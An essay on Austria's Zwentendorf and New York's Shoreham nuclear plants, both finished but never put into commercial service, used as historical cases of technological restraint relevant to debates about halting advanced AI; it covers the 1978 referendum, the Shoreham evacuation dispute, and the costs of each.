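# Zwentendorf and Shoreham: two finished nuclear plants that never went into service, and what they show about technological restraint

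## The question: can a technology be left unused once it is built?

Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, in 1976 but never started it, because a narrow majority of voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in New York State in 1984, tested it at low power, and gave it up in 1989 before it had sold any electricity. Both plants had cost a great deal of money and had nearly everything they needed to run, but neither went into regular service.

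Zwentendorf and Shoreham raise the question of whether a society can build a valuable technology, decide not to use it, and stick to that decision. Much of the recent interest in this question comes from debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in these debates argue that nobody can hold back a technology that is possible and profitable, while others look for historical cases where somebody did. They use the term "technological restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Both plants were already built, so the restraint applied only to deployment.

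### From a finished building to electricity for sale

Both plants are boiling-water reactors. The fuel is uranium, packed into long metal rods that stand in a steel vessel full of water. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split into lighter elements, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, sit among the fuel rods. Operators withdraw them until each split leads, on average, to exactly one more, and the chain reaction sustains itself. The heat boils the water, and the steam drives a turbine that turns a generator. Cooling water from a river or the sea then condenses the steam, and pumps return it to the vessel.

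A new plant goes through several stages between the end of building work and the first electricity bill.

| Stage | What happens | Zwentendorf | Shoreham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished construction | Staff test pumps, valves and controls without nuclear fuel | Reached | Reached |
| Fuel loading | Operators lower the fuel into the reactor vessel | Not reached | Reached |
| First chain reaction | Operators withdraw the control rods until the reaction sustains itself, at almost no power | Not reached | Reached |
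| Low-power testing | Staff run the reactor at a small fraction of its capacity (at Shoreham up to 5%) | Not reached | Reached |
| Full-power licence | The regulator permits operation at full capacity | Not reached | Reached, after the owner had agreed to close the plant |
| Commercial operation | The plant regularly produces electricity for sale | Not reached | Not reached |

Construction of Zwentendorf finished in 1976, and after a two-year commissioning programme little remained to be done except load the fuel. Austria already had the fuel, which may be why some accounts describe the reactor as loaded. In a report under an international convention on nuclear waste, the Austrian government says that all fuel elements were removed in the late 1980s and that the plant never went into operation.

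A nuclear plant is harder to abandon after its first chain reaction. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, and the owner can still ship it away or sell it. Once the reaction has run, even briefly, the fuel contains fission products that are far more radioactive, and neutrons have begun to make the surrounding steel radioactive too. Giving up the plant then means decommissioning it, which involves removing the fuel and radioactive parts so that it can no longer run as a reactor. Austria could abandon Zwentendorf at a lower cost because that plant, unlike Shoreham, had never started a chain reaction.

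Other nuclear plants have also been finished, or nearly finished, and never put into service, although accounts of Zwentendorf often call it the only one. Euronews' *Nuclear power on the rise except in UN watchdog's home, Austria* (2025) makes this mistake, as does *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, from the Austrian museum of contemporary history, the Haus der Geschichte Österreich. The Philippines had all but finished a plant at Bataan, west of Manila, when a new government shelved it in 1986 without loading fuel. In 2024 a South Korean company agreed to study whether it could still be made to run. At Kalkar, West Germany completed a fast breeder reactor (a type designed to make more fuel than it uses) in 1985, failed to obtain the permit to load it, and abandoned it in 1991; the site became an amusement park. Taiwan's state utility completed the main pre-operational tests on unit 1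 of its Lungmen plant in 2014, the government sealed the unit the next year, and voters rejected a restart in 2021. Zwentendorf is, as the plant's website correctly says, the only completed plant that has stayed out of operation because of a national referendum.

### Why a finished plant is the harder test

A government that cancels a planned plant saves the cost of building it. That saving may be reason enough to cancel, so an outsider has trouble telling whether the government acted out of caution or thrift. Abandoning a finished plant does not save the building cost, because that money has already been spent and cannot be recovered. A sensible decision-maker ignores such sunk costs and compares only future costs and benefits.

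Let B be the value of the electricity a plant will produce over its life, K the cost of building it, R the cost of running and eventually dismantling it, and H the expected harm from accidents and waste. Before construction, going ahead makes sense if B is greater than K + R + H. After construction, starting the plant makes sense if B is greater than R + H. Any plant that was worth building is therefore worth starting, unless the estimates have changed, and many plants that were a mistake to build are still worth starting. To oppose starting a finished plant, someone has to believe that H is greater than B − R, which is higher by K than the threshold for opposing its construction.

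For nuclear power, K is very large. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, cites an estimate that construction makes up 80% of the total cost. It also cites American figures that the financial firm Lazard published in 2020. Electricity from a new nuclear plant cost $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour (MWh) over the plant's lifetime, compared with $44 to $73 for natural gas and only $29 for keeping an existing nuclear plant running. At those prices, a utility can decline to order a reactor on financial grounds alone, but it needs some other reason not to run one it already owns.

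An illustrative calculation gives the scale. Take a plant of 700 megawatts (MW), roughly the size of Zwentendorf, that produces on average 70% of what it could, and suppose that each MWh costs $20 less than the same electricity from the plant that would replace it:

700 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 ≈ 4.3 million MWh a year

4.3 million MWh × $20 ≈ $86 million a year

The 70% is about what French reactors achieve, because they adjust their output to demand. American reactors run at full power and reach about 90%. The $20 is AI Impacts' estimate of the cost gap between coal and nuclear power in the United States if regulation there were less costly. That estimate includes construction, so it is probably too low for a finished plant. Comparing Lazard's $29 for an existing nuclear plant with its range for gas gives a saving of $15 to $44 per MWh, or about $64 million to $189 million a year. None of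 these figures are Austrian prices from 1978 or Long Island prices from 1989, and they leave out H.

The $86 million is also available again every year. An owner who mothballs a plant, keeping it in a condition to be started later, has the same incentive to start it each year. A single vote or agreement will therefore keep the plant unused only if something continues to uphold that decision.

R is higher for a plant that has never run than the cost of fuel and staff alone would suggest, because starting it creates a radioactive structure that someone will have to dismantle. The country as a whole can't recover the building cost, but shareholders, customers and taxpayers can still fight over which of them will bear it, so it continues to influence decisions that in theory it should not affect. People are also reluctant to waste what they have paid for, even when economists tell them to ignore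 past spending, which favours starting the plant and makes a refusal even more surprising.

Closing a working reactor is a similar test, and some countries have done it on a much larger scale. Italy shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. AI Impacts reports an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that shutting about half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The estimated benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year. Unlike Zwentendorf and Shoreham, these reactors had earned back part of their cost before they closed.

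### Who asks the question about AI

In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "Technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the line in his newsletter, Obsolete, when introducing his July 2025 article for the *Guardian*. Lovely disputes the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is bound to arrive because it is too useful not to build and because, if one laboratory holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead. He argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices, that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before, and that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) notes that he has since written a book, also called *Obsolete*,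 which according to its subtitle explains how to stop the industry's race to replace people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the same belief in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Under the heading *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they use nuclear fission as their classic example of a regulated technology. They think the United States nearly destroyed its nuclear industry with onerous rules, and they regret it, but they count it as proof that governments can hold a technology back. They concede that nuclear power frightened people because of its association with the bomb, while people associate AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT. They think this shows that the public does not yet understand the threat, but they still believe a technology can be stopped.

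The supplement only gives examples, while AI Impacts tries to estimate the value of what was refused. Its researchers look for what they call resisted technological temptations, cases where an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It puts the value resisted for nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

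The nuclear study by AI Impacts draws four lessons. The first is that whether a country uses a technology can depend on politics, so the technology's advance is not inevitable. The second is that a "warning shot", an accident that alarms people but falls short of a full catastrophe, can push voters and governments to act firmly, though not always wisely. The third is that small groups can block single projects and build national movements on that success. The fourth is that clumsy regulation can accumulate until it slows or stops a technology. The evidence for the first lesson is good, since France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors, while neighbouring Italy, which had access to the same technology, generates no nuclear power.

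A later essay, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, raises a doubt about all three cases. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, is spread over millions of people, so it is unclear whether anyone in particular was tempted. The doubt is weaker for a finished plant, where the likely beneficiaries can be identified. Eight Austrian electricity companies owned Zwentendorf and wanted to run it. But the voters, not the companies, refused, and many of them feared an accident that would have hurt them and their families. Zwentendorf is therefore a clear example of technological restraint, but it doesn't fit well as an example of resisted temptation.

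The legal scholar Matthijs Maas puts the question most directly. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he starts from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who saw "relinquishment" of the most dangerous technologies as the only realistic protection against them, and asks whether relinquishment on that scale is feasible. He lists many past cases of restraint. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb was never built, and a Soviet committee dropped an early plan for a national computer network. Maas claims only that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict, not that it is the rule, and he adds that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past.

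Maas also explains why people underestimate how often it happens. They remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms treaties, but a machine that nobody built gets a footnote at most. Later readers of that footnote tend to assume that the technology would never have worked and that its backers knew it. He grants that this is sometimes true, which weakens his list, because it is hard to prove that a bomb that exists only on paper would have worked. Finished plants are better evidence. German utilities ran reactors of Zwentendorf's type for decades, so an unworkable design cannot explain the Austrian decision.

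However, restraint may become harder after a technology exists even without sunk costs. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that ordinary regulation could halt AI for decades without a police state, but it makes an exception for technologies that someone has already developed. It holds that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy an existing design and see that it is worthwhile.

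Most of this writing treats nuclear power as a whole, either as an industry or as a country's energy policy. Neither Maas nor the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book names Zwentendorf or Shoreham. The AI Impacts study mentions Austria once, in a list of countries where nuclear power is illegal. The local fights it describes, at Bodega Bay in California and Wyhl in West Germany, were over plants that had not yet been built.

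## Zwentendorf: rejected by 30,068 votes, then kept ready to start for years

### A plant that both big parties wanted

Zwentendorf began with hardly any opposition. In 1969 a government of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) issued the general permit for a nuclear plant there. The social democratic Socialist Party (SPÖ), led by Bruno Kreisky, took office the next year and continued the project. Together the two parties won about 90% of the vote, and both believed that a growing economy would need nuclear power. Elisabeth Tauscher (2024), in *Performing a Nuclear Power Plant That Never Was One*, reports local surveys from the early 1970s in which half the respondents favoured the plant, 30% were neutral and 20% were against.

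In March 1971, Kreisky's government decided to build the plant. According to Christian Forstner's chapter in Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, the government thought a Swedish company had made the best offer, but chose a consortium that included two Austrian firms so that Austrian industry could prove itself in reactor construction. Work started in spring 1972. The reactor had a capacity of about 700 MW, enough for roughly a tenth of Austria's electricity, and planners intended to build two more plants.

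Figures for the cost differ. The usual figure for construction is 5.2 billion schillings, or about €380 million at Austria's euro conversion rate. The owner claimed 7.2 billion in compensation in the early 1980s, and Forstner reports that critics today complain of 14 billion. The higher figures probably include interest and years of upkeep.

### How the government helped its opponents

The first protests came mostly from conservatives and the far right. Doctors in Lower Austria, the state where the plant stands, warned of radiation damage in 1969. A health association with roots in the eugenics movement organised marches to the site in 1970. Two years later its leader, Walther Soyka, arrived at a licensing hearing with more than 900 powers of attorney, and the police removed him. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, up to 20,000 people marched against a reactor that Switzerland planned near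 the border at Rüthi. Left-wing groups joined in larger numbers in 1975, after West German demonstrators occupied the building site at Wyhl.

In 1976 the government tried to calm the public with an information campaign. It held debates in ten cities, with experts for and against nuclear power. Florian Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* (2014), explains that the organisers blamed people's doubts on a lack of knowledge and expected an undecided audience. Instead, opponents filled the halls. About 1,000 people came to the Vienna event in January 1977, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that 90% of them were against nuclear power. The opponents elected their own chairman and read out their demands.

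The campaign gave scattered local groups a place to recruit and coverage across the country. According to the Österreichische Mediathek, the national sound archive, radio reporters in 1976 were warning of what would happen to the electricity supply if the plant did not start. Within a year they were covering a heated national argument, much of it about nuclear waste. When a communist group discovered plans for a secret fuel delivery, the protests were so strong that helicopters had to fly the fuel in on 18 January 1978.

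### The failed deal

Kreisky wanted support from outside his own party before starting the plant. In September 1976 the Swedish Social Democrats lost power for the first time in decades, partly because they supported nuclear energy. Two days later Kreisky froze plans for Austria's second plant until it was decided where the waste would go. For Zwentendorf he at first wanted the agreement of all three parties in parliament, including the small Freedom Party (FPÖ), but later he asked only for the ÖVP's.

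The ÖVP had also watched Sweden, and it saw a way back into government. During a year of parliamentary talks, it still supported nuclear power in principle, but it said Zwentendorf's safety was unproven and demanded that Kreisky personally guarantee it. The party's leader, Josef Taus, broke off the talks in the summer of 1978. The SPÖ had an absolute majority and could have gone ahead, but it would then have been solely responsible for a project its rival had begun.

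On 22 June 1978 Kreisky proposed a referendum, and parliament agreed six days later. Anti-nuclear activists, the SPÖ's youth wing and the industrialists' association had all suggested one before, but he had turned them down. He now saw it as a way to take the issue out of the 1979 election. He expected to win, and polls showed a clear majority for the plant.

### The vote of 5 November 1978

In the final count, Austrians voted against starting the plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709 (50.47% to 49.53%), a margin of 30,068 votes. Turnout was 64.1%. The plant's website, on its page *the year 1978*, gives the slightly different provisional count that the minister of the interior read out at 7:30 that evening.

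| State | Against (%) | For (%) | Valid votes as a share of the electorate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 84.4 | 15.6 | 75 |
| Tyrol | 65.8 | 34.2 | 44 |
| Salzburg | 56.8 | 43.2 | 60 |
| Upper Austria | 52.7 | 47.3 | 66 |
| Lower Austria | 49.1 | 50.9 | 70 |
| Styria | 47.2 | 52.8 | 57 |
| Carinthia | 45.9 | 54.1 | 61 |
| Vienna | 44.6 | 55.4 | 62 |
| Burgenland | 40.2 | 59.8 | 66 |
| Austria | 50.5 | 49.5 | 63 |

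If 15,035 people, fewer than one voter in 200, had voted yes instead of no, the yes side would have won. An extra 30,069 yes votes from the 1.8 million people who stayed at home would have had the same effect. Farming regions tended to vote against the plant and industrial ones for it. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, voted narrowly in favour.

### Three explanations for the result

Vorarlberg offers the best evidence of the anti-nuclear movement's influence. The no side led there by 87,317 votes, almost three times its national lead, while the other eight states together voted yes by a majority of 57,249. Vorarlberg had the longest history of anti-nuclear protest. Its main newspaper had opposed nuclear power for years, and even the SPÖ's representatives in the state called for a no. Resentment of the capital also contributed. Forstner traces the local tradition of protest to 1964,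 when about 20,000 people stopped the federal railways from naming a Lake Constance ship after a socialist president. But the no vote would probably not have reached 84% without the campaign against Rüthi.

Bayer puts more weight on the ÖVP. The party told its supporters to follow their conscience, and of its leading figures only Taus clearly came out for a no vote. Turnout was far below the 91% to 92% usual in general elections of the 1970s, and an analysis from 1979 found that many people in districts dominated by the ÖVP had not voted. Bayer concludes that the party's many supporters of nuclear power did not vote because nobody had asked them to. This is plausible, but it depends on what the non-voters thought. In Tyrol fewer than half the electorate cast a valid vote, and two thirds of those who did were against the plant. A higher turnout there might have increased the no side's lead.

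The best-known explanation for the result concerns Kreisky. A few days before the vote, with the polls weakening, he told journalists, "I don't want to say that I certainly won't resign", and added that a no would be a defeat for his party. He probably meant to bring out SPÖ voters, but he also gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote against the plant. Some historians think this tipped the result.

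Heinz Stockinger, an anti-nuclear campaigner from Salzburg, disputes this account in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* (2006). He cites a survey of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980, when Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer, which found 52.5% still against the plant. Among people who were unsure whether they would vote again, or did not intend to, 64% were opponents. The institute that ran the survey thought most of these opponents were SPÖ supporters who would rather stay at home than defy their party. On this reading, loyalty to Kreisky reduced the no vote.

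The survey is too small to settle the matter. With 1,500 respondents, its margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, five times the amount by which the no vote exceeded 50% in 1978. Among those certain to vote, 51.4% favoured the plant. It does show that the country was still evenly divided without Kreisky's hint, so dislike of him cannot be the main source of the no vote. The SPÖ also won the best result in its history in May 1979, with Kreisky still its leader.

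The three explanations are compatible because the margin was so small. The movement, the ÖVP's silence and Kreisky's remark could each have moved 15,000 votes, and the result might have been different without any one of them. The referendum is therefore hard to read as a settled national judgement on nuclear power.

### A ban, and a plant still ready to start

On 15 December 1978 parliament unanimously passed a law against nuclear power, the Atomsperrgesetz. The two-section law, reproduced in full by the legal database JUSLINE, forbids building a plant that generates electricity for the public supply by nuclear fission, or starting one that already exists. Because the vote was unanimous and came a few months before an election, Bayer infers that no party still expected to gain from the subject.

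The law was easier to undo than it looked. Forstner writes that only a two-thirds majority in parliament and another referendum could change it, but neither section of the law contains such a rule. The law was protected by political promises that the parties made. During the debate, speakers from both big parties promised not to reverse the decision without asking the voters again, and the SPÖ later added that it would call a second referendum only with a two-thirds majority. These promises lasted because each party was afraid of acting without the other.

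The plant's owner sued, arguing that the ban amounted to expropriation, and claimed 7.21 billion schillings plus demolition costs and interest. A local court rejected the claim in February 1982, reasoning that the plant had never received an operating permit, so the state had taken away no right to run it. The appeal court disagreed, holding that the property's value lay in the power plant and that a ban on running it came close to abolishing ownership. It asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law. In VfGH (1983) the Constitutional Court upheld the ban, ruling that it closed off only one way of producing energy and violated neither property rights nor equality before the law. The compensation claim was still before the courts in 1984.

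Meanwhile the owner mothballed the plant, and its supporters kept trying to get it started. In 1980 the trade unions launched a petition to repeal the ban. It collected enough signatures to go before parliament, but parliament never decided on it. A rival petition to convert the plant to conventional fuel did not get enough signatures. By 1985 several polls showed a majority for starting the reactor. The organised anti-nuclear movement had largely dissolved after the referendum and could do little about the shift in opinion.

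Fred Sinowatz, Kreisky's successor as chancellor, made the most serious attempt. He governed in coalition with the FPÖ, which opposed nuclear power, so he needed the ÖVP for a two-thirds majority. The SPÖ adopted a referendum question that Taus had once suggested and offered a free vote, so that members of all parties could change their minds without embarrassment. The ÖVP replied that it would agree only to a bill from the whole government, which the FPÖ's position made impossible. On 21 March 1985 parliament voted 91 to 90 for a second referendum, about 30 votes short of two thirds.

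The ÖVP's position was at least partly tactical. According to historians whom Tauscher cites, the party blocked the new referendum but also wanted to keep the plant in working order, and it signalled to the SPÖ that the two might reach an agreement in a future coalition. More than six years after the no vote, the plant was still ready to start. The polls favoured it and many people in both big parties wanted to run it, but a quarrel over who would take responsibility kept it from starting up.

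### Chernobyl and the constitution

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, about 1,000 kilometres from the Austrian border. Rain washed radioactive dust out of the air over Austria, and 336 measuring stations recorded raised radiation (Austrian Parliament, *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl*, 2026). Within a few days in early May, Sinowatz, both presidential candidates and the mayor of Vienna all declared that the Zwentendorf project was over.

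Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl changed. Forstner dates Austria's final no to 1985, because the company that owned the plant went into liquidation after the failed vote in parliament. Bayer agrees that politicians regarded the project as a failure by then, but he places the end of the controversy in 1986. The later date is more convincing as the point when the decision became likely to last, because in 1985 supporters could still have tried again under another coalition. After Chernobyl, public support collapsed and no leading politician wanted to try.

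In 1999 parliament made the ban harder to repeal by putting it in a constitutional act, which only a two-thirds majority can change. Parliament was responding to fears that the single market, which Austria had entered when it joined the European Union in 1995, would let foreign companies move nuclear material through the country or leave it there. The *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999) repeats both parts of the 1978 ban, including the part on existing plants, which applied only to Zwentendorf. It also bans nuclear weapons and most transport of fissile material, and requires compensation for damage from nuclear accidents.

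### Who made Austria anti-nuclear?

Many Austrians remember this as a popular victory that settled the question of nuclear power in 1978. According to the Naturschutzbund, a nature conservation association, demonstrations and calls for a vote pressured the government into announcing a referendum, and the people then rejected nuclear power despite expensive propaganda.

Bayer argues that the story is mostly wrong and that politicians created the consensus. He searched parliamentary records from November 1978 to April 1986 for every debate on nuclear power. He found both big parties looking for ways to reopen the question, and no sign that the movement influenced them. The SPÖ even cited reactors near Austria's borders, which the movement had campaigned against, as proof that the technology was safe. Politicians began to present Austria as a country that had always known better only after Chernobyl,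 when the scandal over presidential candidate Kurt Waldheim had shaken its self-image.

Bayer's evidence is strong for the years after the referendum, when the movement had nearly vanished and the parties alone decided, but weaker for the years before. Parliamentary records naturally show what parties did, and Bayer himself credits the movement with making nuclear power a political issue and breaking the agreement between the parties. Without the movement, there would probably have been no referendum and the plant would have started in 1978.

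Ulrike Felt, who studies science and society at the University of Vienna, asks how believing this memory affects people. According to a summary by Tauscher, her former student, participants in Felt's public discussions about nanotechnology kept returning to two earlier cases, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They saw Austria as a small country that can keep technologies out even when larger neighbours adopt them, and they were proud of this. Felt calls this an "imaginary of the absent", a shared picture of the nation built around things it does not have.

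Bayer's and Felt's accounts are compatible, and the two later wrote a paper together. The parties created the consensus, and the memory now makes it politically damaging for any party to leave it. But in their joint paper, Bayer and Felt warn that the consensus may not be permanent. Austria's earlier enthusiasm for nuclear power also had research institutes, popular stories and national pride behind it, and it disappeared. They argue that the present attitude, too, needs regular repetition, for example in protests against Czech reactors.

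### What Austria got instead

The electricity companies built a replacement plant at nearby Dürnrohr that burned coal and gas. Imports, some of them from reactors in neighbouring countries, covered part of the gap. If coal had replaced all of the 4.3 million MWh a year that a plant of Zwentendorf's size might produce, it would have added nearly 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, at about 0.9 tonnes per MWh. The real figure is lower because hydropower and imports supplied some of the electricity. On top of the sunk construction cost, Austria paid for several years of upkeep and lost whatever it would have saved on fuel. In return, it avoided the risk of an accident and the cost of dealing with the plant's radioactive waste.

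The owner sold the fuel to the United States. West German plants of the same type used spare parts from the reactor, and their staff trained in rooms that would have been too radioactive to enter in a working plant. The regional energy company EVN bought the site in 2005. It has installed solar panels there, and it now rents the building to film crews and festivals and shows thousands of visitors around each year.

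Austria still rejects nuclear power as of 2026, while other countries run 412 reactors and are building 63 more. In 2022 it challenged in court the European Union's decision to classify nuclear energy as environmentally sustainable. A recent poll that Tauscher cites found the consensus against nuclear power intact. But when Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, visitors to Zwentendorf began asking the guides whether the plant could still be switched on.

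## Shoreham: licensed for full power after its owner had agreed to close it

### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) supplied electricity to most of Long Island, which stretches more than 100 miles east from New York City. In April 1965 it announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, on the north shore in Suffolk County, estimated to cost $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) reports that the estimate rose with every revision.

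| Year of estimate | Capacity (MW) | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Not yet chosen | $65–75 million | Not yet set |
| 1967 | 540 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final | 809 | $5.6 billion | 1984 |

Inflation explains little of this. American consumer prices slightly more than tripled between 1965 and 1984, which would have turned $75 million into about $250 million. LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety rules, which grew stricter during construction and forced it to change the design. Other companies building nuclear plants had the same problem. Delay also added to the cost, because LILCO was paying interest on borrowed money before the plant earned anything. That interest came to $2 billion, or 36% of the total.

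In December 1985 the state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, ruled that $1.4 billion of the plant's cost came from management's mistakes and that shareholders, not customers, would have to bear it. The main construction work had ended in 1983, but the backup diesel generators failed in a test that year. This may be why accounts give completion dates between 1983 and 1985.

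### How a county could stop a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, tightened its rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. To license a plant for full power, it now needed reasonable assurance that people nearby could and would get adequate protection in an emergency. The plant's emergency plan had to cover a zone extending about 10 miles from the plant, where a radioactive cloud might force people to leave, and another extending about 50 miles, where it might contaminate food and water.

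The NRC had no police officers or road crews, so these plans relied on state and local governments. A county had no authority over reactor safety, which is a federal matter, but it could now block a licence by refusing to plan for an accident. Newspapers came to call this a local veto, as in the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants*.

Suffolk County had supported the plant for years and had helped LILCO with emergency planning. Public opinion was already turning in June 1979, when more than 15,000 people protested at the building site (Tullis, 2026, *NYS preserves 750 acres around Shoreham nuclear power plant for state forest*). The county began to reconsider in early 1982, and in 1983 it resolved that no emergency plan could protect its residents and that it would not adopt or implement one. Opponents argued that an accident would trap hundreds of thousands of people,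 because the island is narrow and has few roads and bridges to the mainland. Mario Cuomo, who became governor in January 1983, supported the county and kept the state out of the planning too.

Long Islanders also opposed Shoreham because they did not want to pay for it and doubted that LILCO could run it, so it is hard to tell how much of the opposition was about evacuation.

In May 1983 LILCO offered its own plan, in which company employees, private contractors and federal agencies would do the work of the absent officials. The state, the county and the town of Southampton raised almost 100 objections. In ten of them, they argued that a private company had no legal right to perform tasks such as directing traffic, blocking roads, towing cars, sounding sirens and telling the public what to do. In February 1985 a state court agreed that only public authorities could perform key parts of the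 plan. Two months later an NRC licensing board concluded that LILCO could not lawfully carry out the plan.

LILCO appealed, arguing that federal nuclear law overrides state law, that officials would help in a real emergency anyway, and that most of the disputed tasks were unnecessary. *In the Matter of Long Island Lighting Company* (1985), a decision by a Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board, upheld the result. The board reasoned that the federal government controls radiation safety, while traffic, public emergencies and the conduct of companies are ordinarily state matters. The New York laws were old and had nothing to do with nuclear power, which made them hard to attack as an attempt to regulate it.

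The veto still depended on politics. In 1985 the county executive dismissed the law firm that was fighting the plant and accepted LILCO's claim that the county would respond to a real emergency. But the county's resolutions remained in force.

### Testing at 5% power

The NRC did not require an approved evacuation plan for low-power testing, so LILCO could go ahead while the dispute continued. It loaded the fuel in January 1985, received a licence for up to 5% of capacity in July, and began testing in August. Company officials later told the auditors that they had thought they would probably get a full licence and that waiting would only have added to the cost.

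A few months of testing made the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, which added as much as $300 million to the cost of abandoning the plant: $115 million to dispose of the fuel and $181.5 million for decommissioning. This was only about 5% of what the plant had cost to build.

### The federal government gets round the veto

In 1987 the NRC proposed to license plants without the help of state and local governments. Cuomo protested to the commission in person, as did Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, who was fighting the Seabrook plant just across the border in New Hampshire. The NRC adopted the change in October. A utility could now write the emergency plan itself, and the NRC would assume that local officials would cooperate in a real emergency.

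LILCO had made the same argument, which became known as "realism", without success in 1985. It is plausible that no governor would refuse to send police during a nuclear accident. But officials who have never practised a plan may carry it out badly, even if they are willing.

A licensing board accepted the realism argument on 23 September 1988 and approved a full-power licence (Los Angeles Times, *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*). It also excluded the state, the county and Southampton from a case about an emergency drill. An appeal board cancelled the approval in October for two reasons, neither of which was an objection to realism itself. It found that the licensing board had no authority to exclude the three governments from a case before a different panel, and that some questions about emergency planning were still open (Los Angeles Times, *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback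 in License Quest*).

President Ronald Reagan intervened on 18 November with Executive Order 12657 (Reagan Library, 1988). If state or local governments declined or failed to prepare an adequate emergency plan, the order let the Federal Emergency Management Agency write one and take command during an accident. Asked how this would work if local officials objected, an administration official replied, "I'm not sure what the outcome of that would be" (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan Acts to Curb States' Ability to Block A-Plants*).

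### A plant for one dollar

By the time of Reagan's order, LILCO had already agreed once to give up the plant. In July 1986, three months after Chernobyl, the New York legislature had created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which could buy LILCO's shares or property, by compulsory purchase if necessary. If LIPA acquired Shoreham, it had to decommission the plant and could not run the reactor. In the spring of 1988 LIPA bid for the whole company three times, at $8.75, $10 and $12 a share, and LILCO's directors refused each time.

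LILCO and New York both had reasons to settle. LILCO was close to bankruptcy after borrowing billions for a plant that earned nothing, and it could not raise its rates without the state's permission. New York could no longer rely on the evacuation dispute, because the new federal rule made a licence much more likely. In May 1988 they agreed that LILCO would sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar and pay to dismantle it, at a cost then estimated at more than $400 million. In return, LILCO would remain a private company and could raise its rates by 5% a year for the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

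Parts of this agreement needed the legislature's approval by 1 December. A spokesman for Cuomo warned in November that Shoreham would open if lawmakers did not pass the bill. Lawmakers missed the deadline, but Shoreham stayed shut. Cuomo and LILCO signed a second agreement on 28 February 1989, again with a price of one dollar, which went to the Public Service Commission, LILCO's shareholders and LIPA's board for approval. It offered LILCO about a decade of rate increases, and LILCO promised not to operate Shoreham under any federal licence it held or might later receive.

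The Public Service Commission approved the agreement on 13 April. The same month, the NRC voted 4 to 0 to license Shoreham for full power. It was the first American plant licensed on the basis of an emergency plan written by a utility, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. LILCO had agreed not to use the licence before its shareholders voted on the sale, so for a few weeks the licence was a fallback in case they refused. They approved the sale in June.

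A federal licence permits an owner to run a reactor but does not require it to. Supporters of the plant therefore tried to involve the NRC another way, suggesting that it study the alternative of running the plant, and the environmental effects of replacing it, before allowing any further steps towards closure. Richard Kessel (1990), LIPA's chairman, replied in a memorandum that the decision belonged to the owner and the state and needed no federal approval. He argued that the NRC could compel someone to run a reactor only after Congress had declared a war or national emergency. Kessel was defending his own agency's plans, but the NRC did transfer the licence to LIPA in February 1992.

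Both agreements came before the full-power licence. New York bought the plant when it expected to lose the fight over evacuation, before the owner had a usable licence to give up. A law journal article, *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, instead treats the purchase as the state's response to its failure to prevent a licence. It counts such deals among the "innovative and extraordinary means" by which states have weakened federal control of radiation hazards.

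### Who paid

The auditors put construction costs at $5.6 billion and decommissioning, closure and property costs at $965 million. Their summary suggests that the second figure includes the $181.5 million for decommissioning. It also includes $418 million in local taxes and payments in place of taxes, more than twice the decommissioning cost.

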